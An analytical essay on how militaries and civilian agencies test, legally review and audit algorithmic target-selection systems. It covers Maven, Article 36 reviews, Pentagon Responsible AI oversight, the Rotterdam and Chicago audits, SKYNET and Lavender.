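A military that keeps poor records of the results of its strikes depends heavily on what it learned about a system before using it. Before soldiers use a new system, defence ministries have test units measure how well it works and lawyers decide whether its use would be legal. Either group could examine the criteria the system actually uses to select targets, but both can finish their work without doing so.

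### From requirements to operational tests

Testing begins with the requirements, a document that sets out what the system must do. For software that searches drone video, a performance requirement might be to find 90 per cent of the tanks and raise no more than one false alarm an hour. A ministry could also set requirements for the criteria the system uses, such as that repainting a lorry must not change its classification or that a person's district must not affect their score. Testers measure what the requirements specify, so a system that relies on district can pass every test if the requirements don't mention it.

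Engineers from the supplier and the ministry then run developmental tests in controlled conditions and fix the faults they find. They usually have better access than anyone who examines the system later. They can run invented records through the system, read the training labels and inspect the weights, so this is probably the easiest stage at which to check the criteria directly. But their main task is to establish whether the system meets its specification.

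In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the system in conditions that resemble a real mission. These tests show how people and software perform together, so they can show whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations, provided the testers plant some. They are a poor way to identify the system's selection criteria, because a system that selects on colour would get a perfect score if every hostile vehicle on the range were green and every civilian one were white.

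In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts of about half at the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. That December the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's testing policies, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The GAO wanted better testing policies partly to help troops get weapons sooner.

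### Maven's early scores

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven appeared in February 2024, when the journalist Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that it correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to about 30 per cent. The figures came from the 18th Airborne Corps, which had been trying out the software in exercises, not from a published test report. The Pentagon has had more than two years to improve the models, so the figures don't show how Maven performs now.

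The article's figures were hard to interpret even in 2024 because it did not give the number of tanks, the region or the type of sensor. A hit rate also means little without a false-alarm rate.

The figures also don't show how well analysts and software would do together. Suppose there are 1,000 tanks, and the software and the analysts miss them independently. If the analysts search all the imagery themselves and also check whatever the software marks, together they find up to 936. If the analysts look only at what the software has marked, they confirm 504, far fewer than the 840 they would find alone. An army might still prefer the second arrangement because it is much faster. Only an operational test of the arrangement the army means to use can show how many tanks it would miss.

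### Another place, another season

A test score is an average over the conditions in the test set. Suppose a tenth of the images behind Maven's 60 per cent showed snow. The software would have found about 63 per cent of the tanks in the other images. In a winter campaign where half of the images show snow, the same software would find about 47 per cent overall. The share of snow is invented, but the calculation works for any condition that affects the score, such as dust, darkness or camera angle.

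Testers who report a separate score for each condition can correct for a new mix of those conditions, but not for conditions that the test left out. A model tested on bare tanks in open fields has no score for tanks under netting in a town, and an enemy who learns what the software recognises will try to create such cases.

A model's test scores tend to fall even when the new conditions look the same as the old ones. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. The new photographs differed only slightly in how people had chosen them, and neither snow nor enemy deception accounted for the drop.

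A larger drop may mean that the model has learned the wrong criterion. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and it learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Only 12 named snow as a possible feature, but 25 did after seeing which parts of the images the model had used. Military testers who see only correct and incorrect detections are in the same position as the students before they saw those parts of the images. If most training images of tanks came from firing ranges, the model might be detecting churned-up ground, and a test on another range would not reveal this.

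Testers can look for such shortcuts by separating features that normally go together. For example, they can photograph a tank in a car park and a combine harvester on a firing range. This costs more than collecting additional footage of the same kind, and someone must first suspect that the system is relying on the background.

Critics also object that tests concentrate on the objects a system should find and omit protective emblems. The law of war protects medical vehicles and buildings that display a red cross, red crescent or red crystal. Other signs mark cultural property, civil defence and dangerous installations such as dams. If a test set of 5,000 vehicles includes ten marked ambulances and the system classifies all ten as military lorries, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. If the set includes no ambulances, the error doesn't affect the score.

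Testers would need to show a system about 300 marked ambulances, with no mistakes, to establish with 95 per cent confidence that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 for military vehicles. They would also need to vary the emblem's size, angle and condition, and test each sensor separately. An emblem that is clear in daylight can disappear in a thermal image, which is why an annex to Additional Protocol I recommends painting the red part over black primer.

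Such a test would still cover only a fraction of what the law protects. Most schools and homes have no emblem, so a system that recognises every red cross may have no way to recognise them. A clinic may also have taken its emblem down for fear of attracting fire. For buildings like these, the army depends on an accurate no-strike list and on people checking it.

### Legal review under Article 36

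Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not prescribe a procedure or require them to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Pentagon policy has long required lawyers to review new weapons.

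The reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective. Whether soldiers can direct a guided bomb at an objective depends on how close it lands to the aiming point. The reviewer has no reason to examine how the aiming point is chosen, because someone else chooses it.

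When a weapon selects its own targets, the review also covers how it selects them. For the Harpy, the reviewer could check whether any civilian radars resemble those in its signature library. A neural network has no such library to read, so the reviewer has to rely on test results, with the limits described above, and perhaps approve the weapon only for settings that the tests covered, such as the open sea.

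Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system needs a review, because the Protocol does not define "means or method of warfare". Armies have long used maps, binoculars and staff procedures to find targets, and nobody submits those for legal review. But a program that nominates 1,000 people for attack has more influence on who dies than the design of the bomb. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review decision-support systems that form an integral part of decisions to attack. Her approach fits the purpose of the article better, since a state could otherwise avoid reviewing its selection criteria by putting them in separate software.

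How closely lawyers review a system can depend on whether it counts as a weapon. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a US memorandum to speed up the fielding of systems that detect and destroy drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. That is sensible for a simple microphone, but if a sensor's software decides which objects count as hostile drones and a gun fires at them, lawyers will have reviewed mainly the gun, even though the target-selection criteria are in the sensor.

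Under the same memorandum, approvers are to reuse test results and approvals from other services for commanders who face the same threat. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it is risky when the surroundings differ. A detector that did well at a desert base may do badly at a port full of seabirds and delivery drones. According to ExecutiveGov, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and approvers are to issue interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk. An official with doubts about a test therefore has some incentive to approve. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

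Even a thorough legal review covers only the version of the system that was reviewed. Lawyers generally accept that a substantial modification calls for a new review, but the treaty gives no test for whether a new threshold or a retrained model is substantial.

### American rules on autonomy and AI

The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on weapons that select targets. It requires realistic developmental and operational testing, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. If the system later changes, for example through machine learning, the military must retest it. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives this requirement because of urgent military need.

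Semi-autonomous weapons do not need those officials' approval. Under the directive, a weapon that finds possible targets, points them out to an operator and ranks them is still semi-autonomous if the operator decides which to engage. A platform such as Maven, which recommends targets but is not part of a weapon, is even further from the directive's central concern. The strictest American procedure, which applies to software that attacks without an operator's approval, therefore largely leaves out software that recommends targets to an officer, who may approve almost all of them.

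The directive's categories are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update and says that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, which meant by late September at the latest, and a review every year after that. The White House wants the new version to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command.

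The June memorandum also requires testing of AI systems for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A system could pass both tests and still select targets by the wrong criteria, for example by consistently classifying pay clerks as fighters. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for AI, with no role for external regulators. The officers responsible for using a system would then also judge whether its testing was adequate.

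The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. Such doctrine guides staffs as they develop and approve targets, so it affects how people use a fielded system more than how engineers test it.

Congress could turn some of these policies into law. The defence authorisation bill that a Senate committee approved in June emphasises human judgment, but committee approval does not bind the Pentagon. On 21 September, Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put rapid AI adoption ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Reed has separately called on Congress to set clearer rules for military AI.

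Britain's policy is broader. It is a party to Additional Protocol I, and Ministry of Defence lawyers carry out Article 36 reviews of new weapons. A separate 2024 ministry directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers AI across the armed forces, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires teams to assess risks and test systems throughout each system's working life. A British decision-support system would face some formal scrutiny even if lawyers decided that Article 36 did not apply. However, the ministry checks its own compliance and outsiders do not normally see the reviews, so they benefit less than insiders from the policy's wider scope.

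### Ten Pentagon projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" policy, and is a rare attempt to find out what developers actually do. The policy grew out of a set of ethical principles from 2020. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets on matters such as oversight, requirements and trust in the systems, and in 2022 the Pentagon followed with a plan of 64 tasks for putting them into practice. The chief digital and AI officer issues the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies are responsible for carrying it out.

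GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use case each, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to between June and August 2025, before the war against Iran and before the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy put even more weight on speed.

| Question | Answers from the ten officials |
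|---|---|
| Has your office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Do the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 reported that they did not |

The four officials who had identified no risks may have had none to find, or may not have looked yet, since some of the projects were at an early stage. Their projects are therefore not necessarily the safest. The six who reported risks had at least done some of the work of identifying them, which is a purpose of testing.

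The answer about requirements is the most relevant to verification, because requirements determine what testers measure. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ, describes the four projects' requirements as not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes reports more strongly that none of those requirements matched. On either account, the projects' testers probably had little reason to check anything in the tenets that ordinary performance requirements did not already cover.

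The three who did not know about monitoring are also a concern because, if scores change with place and season, only results after fielding show how a system performs where the military uses it. Without monitoring, a system could pass its tests in summer and then fail in snow without anyone noticing.

Other answers were more encouraging. All ten organisations reported taking at least one step to set up governance for their project, and nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, according to EconoTimes. But the survey relied on officials' reports about their own projects, and GAO did not run the systems. Officials could accurately report that an oversight body existed even if it had never examined a feature or a threshold.

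GAO warned against applying its findings to the whole department. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher, so GAO's ten projects make up less than 3 per cent of the total. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent across all projects.

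Military Times reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. With three staff, the division had one person for every 126 known use cases, compared with one for about every 38 if all ten posts were filled. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while the department was restructuring the office above it.

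A working council meant to help the services solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties during the gap that more collaboration might have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that different parts of the department interpret the guidance differently, a problem such a council could settle. Two projects can therefore both claim to follow the tenets after doing quite different checks. In an earlier report, GAO had recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies systematically collect lessons from buying AI, which would help one project learn from another's failures.

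The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the October review, told NPR that they come from a memorandum and are not a departmental instruction. Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported.

GAO recommended giving the council a charter that defines its members' responsibilities and how often it meets, and dealing with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on earlier recommendations about who is responsible for AI work and for identifying the AI workforce. Neither the charter nor the extra staff would require a project to test which features its system uses to select a target.

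## Audits of police, border and welfare selection systems

Outsiders have examined civilian selection systems much more closely than military ones. How much they learned about the criteria depended largely on whether they had the model itself or only records of its output or a few published totals. The most thorough audit examined a system that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The auditors had unusually full access to the system, including the model, although it is not a security system.

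### Rotterdam: the model and its training records

From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for risk of fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners spent two years obtaining and testing the model. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that it used 315 features, including age, sex, district, languages and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so nobody could have learned the criteria by reading the file. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 highest-scoring people. Officials visited some of them at home, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

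The journalists made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). Of the dozens of cities they approached, only Rotterdam handed over its model file, after a year of negotiation. Citing privacy, the city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each feature instead. The journalists then found the underlying records, without names, in the source code of the web page that displayed the charts. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), the public got a full picture of the system six years after the city started using it.

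With the model and the records, the team could run a paired-input test on everyone in the data. To test the effect of sex, for example, they scored each person once as a man and once as a woman. They also compared the scores of the real men and women in the data. They repeated this for every feature, and counted a score as high if it would fall in the top tenth of scores in the real records.

| Feature | Comparing real groups | Changing only that feature |
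|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Almost 1.7 times the expected share of high scores | 1.09 times the expected share (one child) |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to get a high score | More than 1.5 times as likely |

Parents scored high mainly because of other features that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship, whereas other features partly hid the effect of being a woman. The team also tested the model on synthetic records designed to resemble the real ones. In those records, men were slightly more likely than women to get a high score, even though the model scored a woman higher than an otherwise identical man. An auditor with only those records and their scores could easily have concluded that the model disadvantaged men.

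Changing one feature at a time can understate the effect of a criterion that several features measure. About 20 of the features in Rotterdam's system concerned language. When the team changed all the features for Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to get a high score as people with good Dutch. The city has since acknowledged that these features were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

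The training records also gave reason to distrust the most important feature, age. Younger people scored higher, but the data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Some people were in the data because of anonymous tips or because the city had investigated a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood, so the model could have learned whom investigators used to suspect.

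Even with this much access, the auditors could not calculate the model's error rate for each group, because the city withheld the labels showing who had broken the rules. In its own evaluation, the city found that the model was 50 per cent better than random selection. About 21 per cent of randomly checked cases had involved a violation. If "50 per cent better" means one and a half times as many violations per investigation, about 315 of 1,000 high scorers would have broken a rule and 685 would not have.

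Some of the invented records were also unrealistic, such as those of people over 60 with young children. The results apply to the version the city used in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and only 70 per cent of the features were the same as in the 2017–2018 version.

Rotterdam could have done part of this audit itself with a test in its code for whether the model selected too many people of a given sex, age or district, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. France's social security agency has also never audited its own fraud model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021, after later internal checks found bias. Government-backed auditors had also warned that some of the data could bias the results and that people could not tell whether the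 model had flagged them, WIRED reported.

### Chicago: records without the model

Chicago's police used a series of models, best known as the Strategic Subject List, to score people on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. The Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions before the police retired the programme in November 2019. Several outside groups studied the list, but they worked from records and did not test the model itself.

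Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That version scored people by their links to homicide victims. Someone had a link if police had arrested them with a person who was later killed, or with an associate of that person. The plan was to list the 20 highest scorers in each police district and everyone with the maximum score, but police headquarters changed the list before sending it out, partly based on its own intelligence. RAND had everyone's scores, so it could see that many people left off the list scored as high as people on it. The actual criteria therefore included officers' judgment, which a test of the software alone would have missed.

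This overlap also gave RAND a comparison group. Of the 873,281 people with arrest records in police files, 17,754 had links to a homicide victim. RAND weighted this group to resemble the 426 people on the list in age, arrests and other respects. Being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's risk of being shot or killed over the following year. But people on it were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this rests on only nine arrests. The police explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, although it was meant for prevention.

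Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and three of the victims were on the list. The list therefore included 0.7 per cent of the victims (its hit rate), and 0.7 per cent of the people on it were killed within the year (its precision). Saunders and colleagues did not set out to test whether the model was valid, and such rare events are very hard to predict. According to Fortune (2016), the police replied that the programme had "evolved greatly" since the version RAND studied.

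In 2017, after a legal fight with the Chicago Sun-Times, Chicago released nearly 400,000 scores from its Strategic Subject List, along with each person's features but not their names or the formula. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) fitted a simple surrogate model that predicted the scores very accurately. Scores ran from 0 to 500 and fell by about 40 points for every decade of age. Gang membership barely affected them, while having been shot or assaulted raised them considerably. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, found that age explained roughly 89 per cent of the variation in scores.

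Outsiders could also use the released data to check public statements by the police. The police chief had blamed about 1,400 people for much of the city's violence, but the newspaper found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores were involved in less than 20 per cent of the city's gun violence in 2016. A police spokesman said that people came to the department's attention at a score of 250. Posadas counted 287,404 people above that score, or 72 per cent of everyone in the data, so the threshold can't have narrowed the list much.

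Outsiders could reconstruct the system only in part. One influential feature, the "trend" in a person's criminal activity, was a number between −8.2 and 7.3 that the police never explained, so outsiders could tell that it mattered but not what it measured. Individual scores were also hard to explain. South Side Weekly described a teenager with the maximum score who had four drug arrests but had never been shot or arrested for violence. He stood out among 240 others with similar records. With access to the model, a reporter could have changed his details one at a time to find out why.

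The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) drew on internal police data and interviews, and it contradicts some of what outsiders had concluded. Posadas counted 133,474 people in the released data who had never been arrested, but according to the inspector general, the model scored only people with an arrest in the previous four years. The two accounts may differ because the released data left out some kinds of arrest. Posadas also believed that the police recalculated the scores every day, but the police did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so officers were using scores that took no account of new arrests or injuries.

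The inspector general also found that the model counted arrests even when a court had acquitted the person. One district intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was a gang member, but only 16.3 per cent were. Senior staff said that no outside agency had access to the scores, although the county sheriff's office had had access since 2015. An auditor who relied on interviews would have got both facts wrong. When the police announced in August 2019 that they would end the programme, they had still not received the model from the institute that built it, so they could not have inspected their own criteria.

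The model did not use race as a feature, yet 56 per cent of Black men in Chicago aged 20 to 29 had a score, according to Chicago magazine. People entered the system when they were arrested, and the racial make-up of those it scored matched that of arrests in the city. An auditor has to examine who enters the system, as well as how the model ranks them, to find this.

### Los Angeles: the same points table, applied differently

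Los Angeles had no hidden formula for its "chronic offenders". In each police area, analysts read the latest arrest and interview reports, chose people to assess and gave them points. The 12 with the most points went on a list for officers to seek out. Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the table:

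| | Original points | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Handgun | 5 for any past arrest | 5 for each gun incident in the last two years |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on record | 5 for each arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contact" in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

Anyone can work out the effect of such a table by scoring example cases. A gang member on probation whose only violent crime and only handgun arrest were eight years ago had 20 points under the old rules and has 10 under the new ones. A man with three violent arrests in the past two years and nothing else went from 5 points to 15, so he now scores higher than the gang member.

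The inspector general nevertheless found significant inconsistencies in how different areas selected people, and attributed them to weak central oversight and a lack of detailed procedures. No document the office received defined a "quality police contact", which staff said meant an interview card about an incident involving a gun. The threshold also varied by area, because someone with 15 points might make the top 12 in a quiet area but not in a violent one. People received points only if an analyst had first picked them out of the reports.

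The office could see all this because it had the database of people the police had selected and had visited the areas itself. It could conclude little about what the programme achieved. Most people on the lists had few if any recorded contacts with the police, who often reported that they could not find them. The office also could not tie most of the arrests and stops in the database to the programme.

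A local campaign group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, prompted the review by asking for one, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The civilian commission that oversees the police ordered it in August 2018 and received the results seven months later. Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit* reported that the police chief then decided to end the programme.

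*Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026), by the same Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, assesses how useful the city's number-plate cameras were in August and September 2025. Such cameras compare passing plates with a list of wanted vehicles, so the selection criteria are the rules for adding a plate to the list. Counting how many cars the cameras help to recover would not test those rules.

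### Air passengers: totals without records

Under a 2016 European Union directive, each member state screens air passengers' booking data for links to terrorism and serious crime. Software compares passengers with police databases and can also apply criteria set in advance, such as a combination of route and method of payment. An official must review each match by hand before passing it on to the police or another authority.

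According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, the software picked out 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019. Officials passed on the matches for 0.11 per cent of passengers and dropped the rest. The EU Court of Justice later calculated that at least five out of six people identified in 2018 and 2019 had been matched incorrectly.

These totals show that the manual review matters, but they show almost nothing about the criteria, because they combine database matches with criteria matches. Suppose 5,000 of the 5,900 matches came from databases and 900 from the criteria. The 1,100 matches that officials passed on could include none of the 900 criteria matches, which would mean the criteria were always wrong, or all of them, which would mean the criteria were always right. Separate counts for the two kinds of match would show how often the criteria were right without disclosing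 them.

A match that officials pass on is also only a person they thought worth a closer look, not a confirmed criminal. The totals leave out offenders whom the software missed. Zaccour and colleagues warn that organisations can release poor data, claim credit for cooperating and still hide disparities. Published totals like these could have the same effect, even if nobody intends it.

### Two court rulings on secret criteria

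In June 2022, in case C-817/19, the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had brought the case against Belgium's passenger data law. Because the directive calls for criteria set in advance, the Court held that states may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program selected a passenger, officials cannot review the match properly and the passenger may not be able to challenge it in court.

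The criteria must also not discriminate, even indirectly, and must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as those against. A passenger who goes to court must normally be able to examine the criteria and how the program applies them. Where state security is at stake, the judge can still examine both, but the passenger may not be able to.

The ruling is less clear about models that learn once and then stay fixed, such as Rotterdam's, which changed only when staff retrained it. Read literally, the ban covers systems that change themselves, so a fixed model might be allowed. But the Court's concern about unexplained matches applies just as much to 500 fixed decision trees. A points table like the one in Los Angeles would easily meet the requirement, though the Los Angeles review shows that setting criteria in advance does not ensure that everyone applies them the same way.

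In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch government system, without ever seeing its criteria. SyRI combined government data on matters such as benefits, taxes and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil society groups sued the state, which refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state said SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but the judges could not check this. They also could not tell whether the safeguards against bias were enough for a system the state had used only in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

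The case did not reveal SyRI's criteria, but the court in effect counted the state's secrecy against it by treating the lack of any way to verify the system as a reason to strike down the law. This remedy doesn't require an auditor to have access to the model, though it does require a court with jurisdiction and claimants it will hear.

### Why these conditions seldom hold in war

Most of the people these systems selected were still alive and could be contacted. Reporters in Rotterdam interviewed more than a dozen people who had been investigated for fraud and used the interviews to decide which combinations of features to test. After an air strike, the person the software selected may be dead, and the survivors may not know that software was involved.

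The civilian audits also relied on records of what happened to people the system had not selected. RAND could count homicide victims whether or not they were on Chicago's list. Rotterdam knew how common violations were because it had investigated some recipients at random. An army could investigate a random sample of people to estimate how many are militants, but that would take analysts away from urgent work, and the files on most of those people would probably be too thin to show whether they were militants.

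Legal access is weaker too. American freedom of information law exempts properly classified defence information, and EU law leaves national security to the member states. Foreigners in a war zone may have no court that will hear them. Bodies that oversee intelligence services can sometimes see information withheld from the public, but they usually can't publish the kind of detail that allowed others to check the work in Rotterdam and Chicago.

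Audits can also be too slow. By the time RAND's evaluation came out, Chicago's police were on the fifth version of their model, and nobody had evaluated versions two to four. The Los Angeles review was faster but still took seven months. The United States reported striking 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, far less time than either audit took.

Military detention is the closest military equivalent to the civilian cases because the detainee is alive, the army keeps a file, and a board or court may review the evidence. If an army used the same software to nominate people for detention and for attack, it could check how many of the detainees turned out to belong to the armed group. This would be only a rough guide to the accuracy of the strike nominations, since commanders may detain people in areas they control and attack people elsewhere, where the intelligence is likely to be worse.

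## Leaked documents, witnesses and investigations after strikes

Armies rarely release anything like the files behind the Rotterdam and Chicago audits. Outsiders learn about military selection criteria mostly from leaked documents, anonymous witnesses and investigations after something has gone wrong. A leaked document is often genuine but may describe a trial that went no further. A witness can describe how people used a system, but usually saw only one part of the operation and has no documents to support the account. Investigators at a bomb site can find evidence about the weapon and the building, but hardly any about the software.

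### SKYNET

In May 2015 the news site The Intercept published slides that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The slides, from 2012, describe SKYNET, a program for finding al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan. American intelligence had found Osama bin Laden the year before by tracing one of his couriers, so the NSA had good reason to look for others.

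The program used metadata showing which phone contacted which, when, and through which mast. Analysts turned this into about 80 features for each phone. Some covered travel, such as overnight trips and journeys between Peshawar and Lahore. Others covered habits that might suggest caution, such as only receiving calls, switching the phone off often, or swapping SIM cards and handsets. The NSA fed the features into a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined into a score.

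The NSA had only seven known couriers, whom it compared with 100,000 people picked at random. It trained a model on six of the couriers and tested whether the model could find the seventh. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of everyone else. Adding phone numbers from earlier intelligence reports to the training data cut this to 0.008 per cent.

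In a February 2016 Ars Technica article, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup put the number of people covered at 55 million. At that scale, false-positive rates of 0.18 and 0.008 per cent mean 99,000 and 4,400 people wrongly flagged. Nobody has published the number of couriers, but if there were 1,000 among the 55 million, the version with the lower rate would find 500 of them and wrongly flag about nine other people for each one found. The rates are also uncertain, because 0.008 per cent of 100,000 is only eight people, and the miss rate depends on where seven people's scores fell.

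One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden. A slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he denied, and also notes that he worked for Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers militants has to travel to the same towns as their couriers and call some of the same people. In effect, SKYNET therefore scored people more on whether they traveled and made calls like couriers than on whether they were couriers.

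People still disagree about whether SKYNET chose targets for attack. Grothoff and Porup argued that it might have contributed to the deaths of thousands of innocent people, and quoted a 2014 remark by Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA: "We kill people based on metadata." Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the slides describe work in progress and contain no evidence that anyone used the scores to decide whom to kill. Zaidan later sued the US government, claiming he was on a kill list. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his case because the alleged link between SKYNET and such a list was speculative.

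Robbins's argument is the stronger one on the public evidence. The slides are good evidence of the features, the labels and the test results, because the NSA's own staff wrote them for colleagues. They do not show what threshold the agency used in practice, if any, or what happened to people who scored above it. An agency hunting for al-Qaeda's leaders might also prefer following a courier to killing him. SKYNET's output could still have reached a strike list through another office.

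### Lavender

The evidence about Lavender comes from witnesses rather than leaked slides. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The officers described a system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, about 1.6 per cent of the population. The Guardian reported the same testimony that day, but Abraham had shared it with the newspaper, so its article adds no new witnesses.

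The claims in the article rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 | Officers' accounts | Nobody has published a document or a screenshot |
| Changing phones or addresses often, or sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant, raised the score | Examples in a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit | The book describes a system of this type in general |
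| The training labels included civil defence workers | An officer who worked with the team that trained the system | A single witness |
| The threshold moved, and the list grew and shrank with it | Officers' accounts | No values or dates |
| A sample check found 90 per cent accuracy | Officers' accounts of an internal check | Nobody has published the check |
| Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person | An officer describing his own work | Others may have taken longer |

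The features are the most widely repeated detail, but they are among the least reliable because they come from the book. The officer's account of the training labels is more valuable. He said the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He worried that a model trained on their communications would more often pick out civilians when the army applied it to the whole population. Other officers said the system flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and people carrying a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

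The 20-second check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. It would catch a misidentification if a woman was carrying a militant's old phone, but not if a man was.

The Israeli army denied most of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's further restrictions.

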